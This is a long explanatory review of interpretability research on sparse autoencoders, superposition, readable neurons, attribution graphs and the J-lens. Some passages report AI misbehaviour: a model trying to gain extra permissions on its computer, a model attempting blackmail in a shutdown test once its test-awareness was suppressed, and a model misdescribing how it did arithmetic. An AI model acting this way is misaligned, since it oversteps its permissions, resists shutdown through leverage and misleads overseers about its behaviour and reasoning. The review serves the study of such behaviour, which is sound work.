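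Bricken and colleagues interpreted such splitting as added detail, with small and large dictionaries describing the same things more or less finely. The base64 case supports this, because the finer features matched real differences that nobody had thought to look for. But as the dictionary grew, some features merged and others disappeared. A small SAE had one feature for all "P" tokens at the start of a word, which larger SAEs replaced with many features for "P" in particular contexts. Researchers may therefore get different answers from different dictionaries about how many features a model has, or whether it has one for a certain concept.

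Arora and colleagues list a related fault, absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The penalty in the loss encourages this. Suppose a model represents the word "short" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "begins with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with a feature for each direction incurs a penalty of (1 + 1)λ = 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2λ ≈ 1.41λ. The SAE therefore tends to learn a "short" feature that includes the initial letter, and its "begins with S" feature does not activate on that word. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would unknowingly miss such words.

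Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular history of the field, describes how the mood changed in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model, and features that had looked specific proved vague on closer inspection. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

### Simpler methods did better

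In January 2025 the benchmark AxBench compared SAEs with much simpler tools on two Gemma models, and SAEs were not competitive at either of its two tasks. The first task was to make a model write about a chosen concept, and asking for it in the prompt worked better than any method that altered activations. The second was to detect a concept, and a better tool was the direction found by subtracting the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

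Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, even in kinds of request absent from their training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

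SAEs can also draw attention to something nobody was looking for, an advantage these comparisons leave out. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic still used one this way when investigating why its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. The SAE showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. This was a useful lead, but when researchers suppressed the features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to reason against such actions.

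A method that is good at suggesting hypotheses can still be a poor detector. The 2025 results undermined the hope that a dictionary would list the model's own concepts so accurately that every other task became easier. That hope weakened further when researchers found that SAEs also produce readable features from networks with random weights.

### Where the three claims come apart

Neurons can be mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to build networks with clean neurons by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules superposition out. The neurons were still mixed, and a small calculation explains why. Suppose that four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common and each calls for a different next word. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If it turns on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in that case and has to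 guess among three words otherwise. The average loss, in the standard measure for language models, is

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Finding one does not show that the network represents more features than it has neurons.

Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons. The compressed list h in the toy model has no activation function of its own. Rotating all the arrows together would leave the network's behavior unchanged, so the two coordinates of h have no special status. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that an activation function singles out, as in an MLP layer, and they say the residual stream has none. It could therefore hold a huge number of overlapping features with fairly little mixing in the neurons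 that read from it and write to it. The team also trained other small networks in which neurons computed with features in superposition, so mixing is possible in neurons too. How common it is in large models has to be measured separately, but in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still named superposition as a reason why neurons often respond to unrelated concepts.

The success of an SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet is weak evidence about neurons for the same reason, since Templeton and colleagues trained it on the residual stream. The failures of SAEs don't refute superposition either, because a network could be full of superposed features that SAEs recover badly. Storing sparse features in a small space is easy, but no efficient general method is known for recovering them exactly, and an SAE only approximates a solution.

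The failures of learned dictionaries removed a practical reason for avoiding neurons. Researchers had trained a second network and accepted its errors because they thought the original neurons were unreadable. Arora and colleagues cite the dictionaries' faults as grounds for returning to neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

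## The 2026 evidence that most neurons can be read

In 2026, researchers at Transluce (a research lab), Goodfire (an interpretability company) and Anthropic re-examined single neurons and found them much easier to understand than the field had believed. Their studies measure different things. A few neurons can control a behaviour even if nobody knows what any of them means, and a neuron that people understand well may hardly affect the output.

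### Circuits made of neurons

The first study, by Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford, appeared in January. It asked how many neurons a model needs for one grammatical choice. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, received the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and had to prefer "are" to "is". The team ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top few as a candidate circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations. Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. Then

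faithfulness = (C − N) / (A − N)

where A is the value of m in the intact model, N its value with every neuron fixed, and C its value with only the circuit left free. If A is 4, N is 0 and C is 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. The team also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and freeing everything else. This second score should be close to 0, because otherwise the model has a backup outside the circuit.

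About 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, came close to perfect on both scores. Circuits built from SAE features were about the same size.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices of method. The first was what to compare with SAE features. Earlier researchers had used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, the vector produced when the block's last table of weights mixes all the activations. No activation function acts on those coordinates separately, so nothing encourages a feature to line up with one of them. When the team used the activations themselves, the circuits shrank by a factor of 100. The second choice was how to rank neurons. The usual method estimates a neuron's effect by changing its activation in small steps and averaging the results, which is noisy in deep networks. The team's replacement, RelP, treats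 the model as approximately linear around each input, and it closed the remaining gap. The approximation affected only which neurons the team picked, because the final tests used the original model.

So part of the case against neurons came from measuring something other than neurons. But choosing between "is" and "are" is an easy task, and a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. Arora and colleagues tested more directly whether neurons have readable meanings, using questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that encoded the intermediate steps, such as the step from the city to its state, and altering these neurons could change the answer. However, the team had picked these neurons for their large effects, so the finding provides little evidence about the typical neuron.

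### The cats, cars and dogs again

Nick Cammarata makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the neuron for cats and cars famous. The essay argues that *Zoom In* misread its best-known examples.

According to a Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spray from a fireboat, and round things push it in the opposite direction. In this account, the program that generated images for the neuron in *Zoom In* could take shortcuts, and because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs, it tended to add whiskers and fur that the neuron did not need. When Cammarata's team forced the program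 to excite the neuron in the way that real photographs do, the animal parts disappeared.

Foxes and fireboats are a fair test of the "V shape" description, because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". But "V shape" is loose enough to fit a great many photographs. The test would be more convincing if Cammarata's team had also predicted which V-shaped things the neuron doesn't respond to. The description also has to cover the cat legs that *Zoom In* listed.

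The second example was the car signal that seemed to hide among dog neurons. *Zoom In* supposed that later layers read the car back out of that combination, but Cammarata now reports that nothing reads it. The team reportedly followed the signal through the network, cut connections to see what changed, and found that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera with its two sides symmetrical. The signal from cars seen from the front passes through them to both the car and the dog classifiers. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the kind that *Zoom In* described. If the new reading is right, the field has lost its only worked example of superposition in a large vision network.

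Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the researchers who first studied it. Cammarata blames the architecture. With changes like those later designers introduced to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, even though the model size and training data are the same. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a separate neuron for each kind.

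In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a network packs unrelated features together when it runs out of room, those ten neurons should have mixed unrelated features. Cammarata reports that all ten were readable and just covered more, with one combining ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence about that layer, but a weaker test of superposition than it seems. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks overlapped features only when the features were rare, and dropped the less important ones when they were common. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so the superposition hypothesis may not predict mixed neurons in this layer.

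*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) also provides direct evidence on the other side. The study compared neurons with directions from a learned dictionary in two older vision networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Its 481 participants saw sets of nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, next to nine contrasting images, and chose which of two further images belonged with the first set. They did better with the dictionary directions, and the advantage grew in the deeper layers.

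People's failures in this task partly reflect how hard it is to guess a rule from nine pictures. Someone who sees a fox, a flame and a car may well not think of a V. But people faced the same difficulty with the dictionary directions and still did better on them. 高 reports that Cammarata found SAE features to be several times broader than neurons, which seems to point the other way. Both results could be correct, because a broad category such as "dog" is easier to recognise than a narrow one such as "object facing the camera". They also come from different networks and different kinds of dictionary.

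### Ninety per cent of poles

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. This estimate attracted the most attention.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in this kind of model multiply two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the incoming vector, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. If the gate gives 2 and the second factor is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts six times its output vector from the residual stream. A positive activation adds a multiple of the same vector.

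Counting poles separately is reasonable because the rest of the model receives opposite signals from them, but it changes the question. If a neuron responds to chess when its activation is positive and to tax law when it is negative, each pole has one clear meaning, yet most researchers in 2022 would have called the neuron polysemantic.

The number also depends on whether one counts weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron whose strong activations concern the Titanic, while its weak ones extend to related topics, including other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An audit can also make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations looked unrelated but occurred where the next word was "boat", which the team's tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were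 not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against treating any single score as precise.

Most of what still looks like mixing is what the essay calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, although the first and last patterns have nothing obvious in common.

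This is where the estimate is most open to error, because a patient enough reader can connect almost any two things in a few steps. Let s be the true share of poles with one main job, d the chance that the audit recognises such a pole, and f the chance that it finds one main job in what is really an arbitrary mixture. The audit then reports

s × d + (1 − s) × f

Suppose d is 1 and the reported share is 90%. Then s is 90% if the audit never reports a false connection, 80% if it reports one for half of the arbitrary mixtures, and 50% if it reports one for 80% of them. Researchers could measure f by shuffling together the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and giving the result to the same auditor.

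Training records can also help test whether this explanation is just a story made up to fit the finished neuron. If neurons grow as Cammarata describes, the neuron should respond to "diy" earlier in training than to "do it yourself", whereas an arbitrary mixture should show no such order. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and reports that the pattern holds wherever they have looked.

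### Descriptions that predict

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, makes narrower claims that are easier to check. Published on 10 November with Cammarata as a co-author, it studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, many small MLP blocks, called experts, replace the single large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

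The team first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. The team uses this result to defend describing only strong activations, on the grounds that the weak ones contribute little.

How much a 2.9% rise in loss matters depends on how it is spread across tokens. Suppose the loss starts at 2 nats per token, so the average rise is 0.058. If the rise is spread evenly, the model gives each correct token about 6% less probability, which hardly anyone would notice. If it all falls on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, and the correct token becomes about 330 times less likely. A researcher who cares about rare behaviour would want to know which case is closer to the truth.

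To find out what the strong activations are for, the team next traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar causes and uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, though the two words have little in common except their ending. Tigges and colleagues accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic", that is, they have more than one meaning.

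AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested in three ways. Given only the description, another model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages in which the neuron fired. The model could also estimate the neuron's activation on each token. When the team removed a neuron and used these estimates in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could in principle repair for strong activations. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

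The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "places in the American West" would probably do nearly as well as "Colorado" at separating passages about Colorado from random ones. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Strong firings are also much rarer in ordinary text than in a balanced test. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. That share would be higher if most of the judge's errors were missed firings rather than false alarms, but the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

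Recovering 73% of the damage is stronger evidence, because the judge had to get the size and place of each activation roughly right, and the score came from the model's loss rather than a reader's judgment. The figure is somewhat inflated because it is a share of the ceiling, not of the total damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and a replacement could at best repair 8, then 73% of the ceiling would be 5.8 units, or 58% of the total damage.

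Writing text that sets a new activation record for a neuron is even harder with a wrong description, but an incomplete description can be enough. An agent whose description mentioned only Colorado could still strongly excite the Colorado neuron without revealing that it also responds to tornadoes.

All these results depend on the text that the team used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post that praises the work, testingthewaters (2026) asks what that text contained. People want to look inside models partly to explain surprising behaviour, which often comes from unusual input. testingthewaters would like to see five kinds of text tested: patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, the odd tokens that make models malfunction, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. testingthewaters also proposes that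 an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. That standard is hard to meet for a neuron that fires on the word "Colorado" in a passage about Colorado.

### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), repeats the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The group capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

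In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
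| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons that controlled subject–verb agreement, because the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine the choice between two forms of a verb, while inneratom-ai looked for all the neurons that the model needs for its complete prediction over the whole vocabulary. Explaining one decision may take only a few hundred neurons, but a complete account of a single token would need hundreds of thousands, and more as models grow.

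The group also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. This model has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Goodfire had left the shared expert untouched. With it included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%. The model is still sparse by either count, and sparser than any of the Gemma models.

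Neurons in experts look very selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but in two mixture-of-experts models much of this selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so if those tokens are already alike, any neuron in that expert will look selective. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program in place of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the same may not be true there.

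The study counts the neurons that matter but does not examine what any of them means. It therefore does not contradict the claim that people can read most neurons, although its title suggests otherwise. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

### What a neuron writes

Most earlier work described a neuron by the text that makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap also looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron adds the same vector every time, and only its size and sign vary, so researchers can interpret the vector once and check it in different contexts. They translated these output vectors into words with the J-lens.

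One neuron in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the word "John" in both cases, though judged by its inputs alone it is a textbook polysemantic neuron. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The J-lens may miss a second concept that has no name, but even if it caught only one in five of these mixtures, the true rate would be about 5%, still far from the old picture. A more serious doubt is whether "John" is a concept. Two men who share a name have little else in common, so a neuron that writes the name does something simple and understandable without grouping things that belong together. That is enough for people who want to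 know which words a neuron promotes, but it may not satisfy people who hoped that each neuron would stand for one idea.

The study also addressed two other reasons for avoiding neurons. Researchers had found that representations seem to change between layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had also found that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it.

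Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons with tools that need training. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These results are respectable because neurons need neither labels nor extra training, but someone who has labelled examples should normally use them.

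### Why the answers changed

In 2023 OpenAI's automated method gave high scores to about 0.3% of GPT-2's neurons. The share rises to 1.7% by what Cammarata, who started the project, calls its most generous measure. The 2026 estimate is that 90% of neurons can be read. Between the two estimates, researchers changed their tools, the networks they study and what they count as readable, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

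The InceptionV1 results partly separate the effect of better tools from the effect of a better architecture. According to 高, the new tools make the original network considerably more readable. But Cammarata says that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained, and that the last layer becomes almost fully readable only with a better architecture. So better tools helped with that layer but were not enough on their own.

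It is harder to say whether something similar happened in language models. 高 reports that Cammarata has said better models tend to be easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of vision networks which concluded that larger models were no more interpretable. Both could be right, since a larger model is not necessarily a better-designed one. The obvious experiment is to run the 2026 procedure on the same GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI scored in 2023. If most of them are readable, the main problem was the old tools; if they remain obscure, newer networks really are easier to read.

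The definition of a readable neuron has become looser. Researchers now count positive and negative activations separately, give most weight to strong activations, accept a chain of related meanings as one job, and sometimes judge a neuron by its output when its inputs look mixed. There is a good argument for each choice, usually that it follows what the rest of the network responds to. Together these choices must raise the score, but they probably don't account for most of the rise, because looser rules would not have helped the rater in Anthropic's 2023 study, who could make nothing of the median neuron. However, that study's tiny network may have been a bad guide to large ones.

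Rereading the old evidence affects beliefs more than measurements. The bad scores of GPT-2's neurons didn't depend on the cat-and-car neuron. But because of that neuron, many people believed the scores reflected how networks work, and so had less reason to suspect the tools.

### What remains of the settled view

The evidence now contradicts the claim that neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, at least for strong activations in recent language models. Three organisations reached this conclusion by different routes, but their agreement is narrower than that suggests, because Cammarata co-wrote both Goodfire studies, and Transluce and Anthropic both relied on Llama 3.1 8B. The old claim may still be roughly right for weak activations, though Goodfire's results suggest that it matters less there. Specialists as a whole have not abandoned the claim, as the November 2026 survey by Barez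 and colleagues illustrates. The claim is on its way to being overturned, and an independent labelling study with a measured false-alarm rate could settle most of the remaining questions.

Superposition is now a weaker explanation of mixed neurons, but the hypothesis itself is stronger than the essay's readers might think. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats mixed neurons as an observation, which people can make without accepting any theory about the cause. The rereading of InceptionV1 removes the best-known examples of superposition causing neurons to be mixed. It cannot refute superposition in the residual stream of a language model, because InceptionV1 has no residual stream.

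In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) defends this combination of compression in the stream and little or none in the neurons. Compression is more necessary in the stream because many more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Suppose that a model has 30 layers of 16,000 neurons and a stream of 4,000 dimensions. Then 480,000 neurons write into 4,000 dimensions, or 120 neurons for each, and their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit to the network. Goodfire also used a method that splits a model's weights into working parts and found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, so the parts did not have to share neurons. However, the method could have missed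 some parts. Linsefors limits the whole argument to models near full capacity.

The 2026 studies of neurons have the least effect on the claim that a learned dictionary can undo the mixing. Simpler methods had already weakened that claim in 2025. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study still found dictionary directions easier to recognise in older vision networks. In the MLP layers of a language model, researchers now need a dictionary less, since the neurons are at least as good a place to start. The residual stream has no neurons, so reading it still requires a dictionary, a probe or a lens.

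## What models compute but do not say

Many beliefs about language models come from reading their output. A model produces one token at a time, which suggests it looks only one token ahead. When asked how it solved a sum, it describes the method taught at school, which suggests it used that method. In 2025 researchers examined one model's internal computations and found evidence against both inferences. In 2026 the researchers who built the J-lens drew a much broader conclusion about how models reason.

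### Tracing a single answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. To draw it, the researchers replace the model's MLP neurons with features from a learned dictionary and hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a plain sum, to which every earlier feature contributes

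activation × weight

For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6 towards a feature that promotes "Austin", and a "capital" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards the same feature. Each contributes its activation times its weight, which is 3 for "Texas" and 2 for "capital", so "Texas" supplies 60% of their combined input.

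The dictionary reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, and the graph doesn't explain why attention moved information from one position to another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. They found the graphs satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come mostly from that quarter, so those cases can show that a mechanism exists but not how often the model uses it.

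### A rhyme chosen in advance

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers set out to show that a model did not plan ahead when writing verse. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, but they found that it did plan ahead.

In one test, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed that a "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed this feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme.

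The words in the middle of the line are the best evidence of planning, because a feature that affected only the last word would not have changed them. In the 2026 J-lens experiment on rhyme, for example, a newer Claude model was about to end a line with "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" at the start of the line, it wrote "the morning light". The two results come from different methods and different models, but both concern single lines of verse, so they provide little evidence about planning over a page.

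### Two routes to 95

The graph shows that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer, because the next candidates are 85 and 105.

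To test the second route, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8, as it should.

When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It probably gave this explanation because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and learned to do arithmetic separately, by being trained to get the answers right.

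The evidence for the two routes is stronger than the evidence that the model's explanation is false. The intervention confirmed that the last-digit route affects the answer. But the claim that the model didn't carry the 1 is based on finding no such step in the graph, and these graphs miss part of what the model does. Still, carrying would be redundant if the two routes are enough to produce the answer.

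### How the Jacobian lens works

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. The J-lens is more general because it averages over many contexts. Its inventors, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, give the calculation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The lens is built on the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream when one number at layer ℓ increases slightly. The team calculates this table for each position t and for the same or any later position t′, then averages over positions and prompts:

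Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation hℓ, they multiply it by this average, rescale the result, and apply the model's unembedding matrix:

scores = W_U norm(Jℓ hℓ)

The words with the highest scores form the readout. If Jℓ left the activation unchanged, this would be the older logit lens.

Averaging across prompts separates the words an activation generally makes the model more likely to output from its side effects on a particular prompt. Suppose nudging the activation slightly in some direction raises the score of "soccer" by 2 on each of four prompts, and changes the score of "the" by 6, −5, 3 and −4. The average changes are 2 for "soccer" and 0 for "the", so the lens links that direction to "soccer".

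An earlier method, the tuned lens, also uses one table per layer but trains it to predict the model's final output. This makes it better at predicting the output but worse at revealing the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from the middle layers onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### Five tests for a workspace

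Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to test an idea from brain science called global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The theory holds that the brain consists of specialised processors that mostly work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. They apply the theory only to access consciousness, the availability of information for speech and reasoning, and take no position on whether models feel anything.

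Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. The team approximates an activation as closely as possible with a sum of a few of these directions, and calls the result the activation's J-space component. They tested whether these components have five properties of a workspace. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

First, the model can report these representations. The researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", and they also inserted a "lightning" direction while the model read a question about whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered that the thought was about lightning and did not use the word elsewhere in its reply.

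The second is control. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Instructions to ignore a concept reduced its presence but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, when the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, the word "python" rose in the readout. A probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed, although it responded strongly to real Python code.

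To test reasoning, the team used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to identify a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

A workspace should also let many processes use the same information. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps of number words never worked. Across all four subjects, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The number swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, as the two routes to 95 might suggest, or because it represents them in directions that the lens doesn't match.

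The fifth property is selectivity. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space* interprets this as two routes for the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

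A test with line lengths gave a similar result. To break lines in the right place, a model must track how many characters it has written, but no numbers appeared in the readout while it did so. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

### Suppressing the words

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model can do without the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output the word it was about to produce.

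The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model did almost as well as before at multiple-choice exams, judging the tone of a text and finding an answer in a passage. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On school mathematics problems, its performance fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

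The paper describes the tasks the model could still do as automatic and the ones it got worse at as flexible, but some results don't fit this division well. Simple recall of facts is supposed to be automatic, yet the model also did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. The tasks it got worse at also tended to involve composing an answer, while most of the others involved choosing or copying one.

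Another suppression experiment suggests that a model's behavior in a safety test can depend on whether it recognizes that the test is staged. In the test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 handles email for a company and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. With nothing suppressed, it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

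Neel Nanda discusses this experiment in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned. Removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and not writing them may itself change how the model behaves. The experiment therefore shows that the directions affect behavior, but not how much of that effect comes from the model recognizing a test without saying so. Even so, the original clean record was weaker evidence of good character than it looked.

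### How small the J-space is

The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but several of them may express the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

These figures depend on how many directions the researchers allow. The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so without a limit the J-lens directions could combine to form any activation, and the J-space would contain everything. Gurnee and colleagues mostly stop at 25 because further directions help no more than random ones, and they acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

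*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* (Viswanath, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on where the boundary of the J-space is drawn. Viswanath used a different rule, which counts the r leading directions of the lens as the J-space, to split each concept into a part inside it and a part outside it. Viswanath then injected each part separately into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and asked the model what it detected. With r = 200, the model named the concept about half the time from the outside part and never from the inside part, the opposite of Anthropic's result. With r = 2,000, it named 80% of concepts from the inside part and none from the outside part.

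Viswanath chose the second boundary after seeing the first one fail and comparing several others, so the clean split needs confirmation on new concepts. Another finding depends less on the boundary. Injecting the outside part raised the log-probability of the concept's word in neutral text by 13.7 to 21.1 nats on average. An increase of 13.7 nats multiplies the word's probability by almost 900,000, though from a tiny starting value. Representations outside the J-space can strongly influence a model without appearing in its reports. The injections were artificial, but the Spanish passage and the line breaks suggest the same under more natural conditions.

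### The brain researchers' view

Anthropic also invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark. They are especially impressed that a workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it. They have an obvious interest in their theory's success, but they list important differences.

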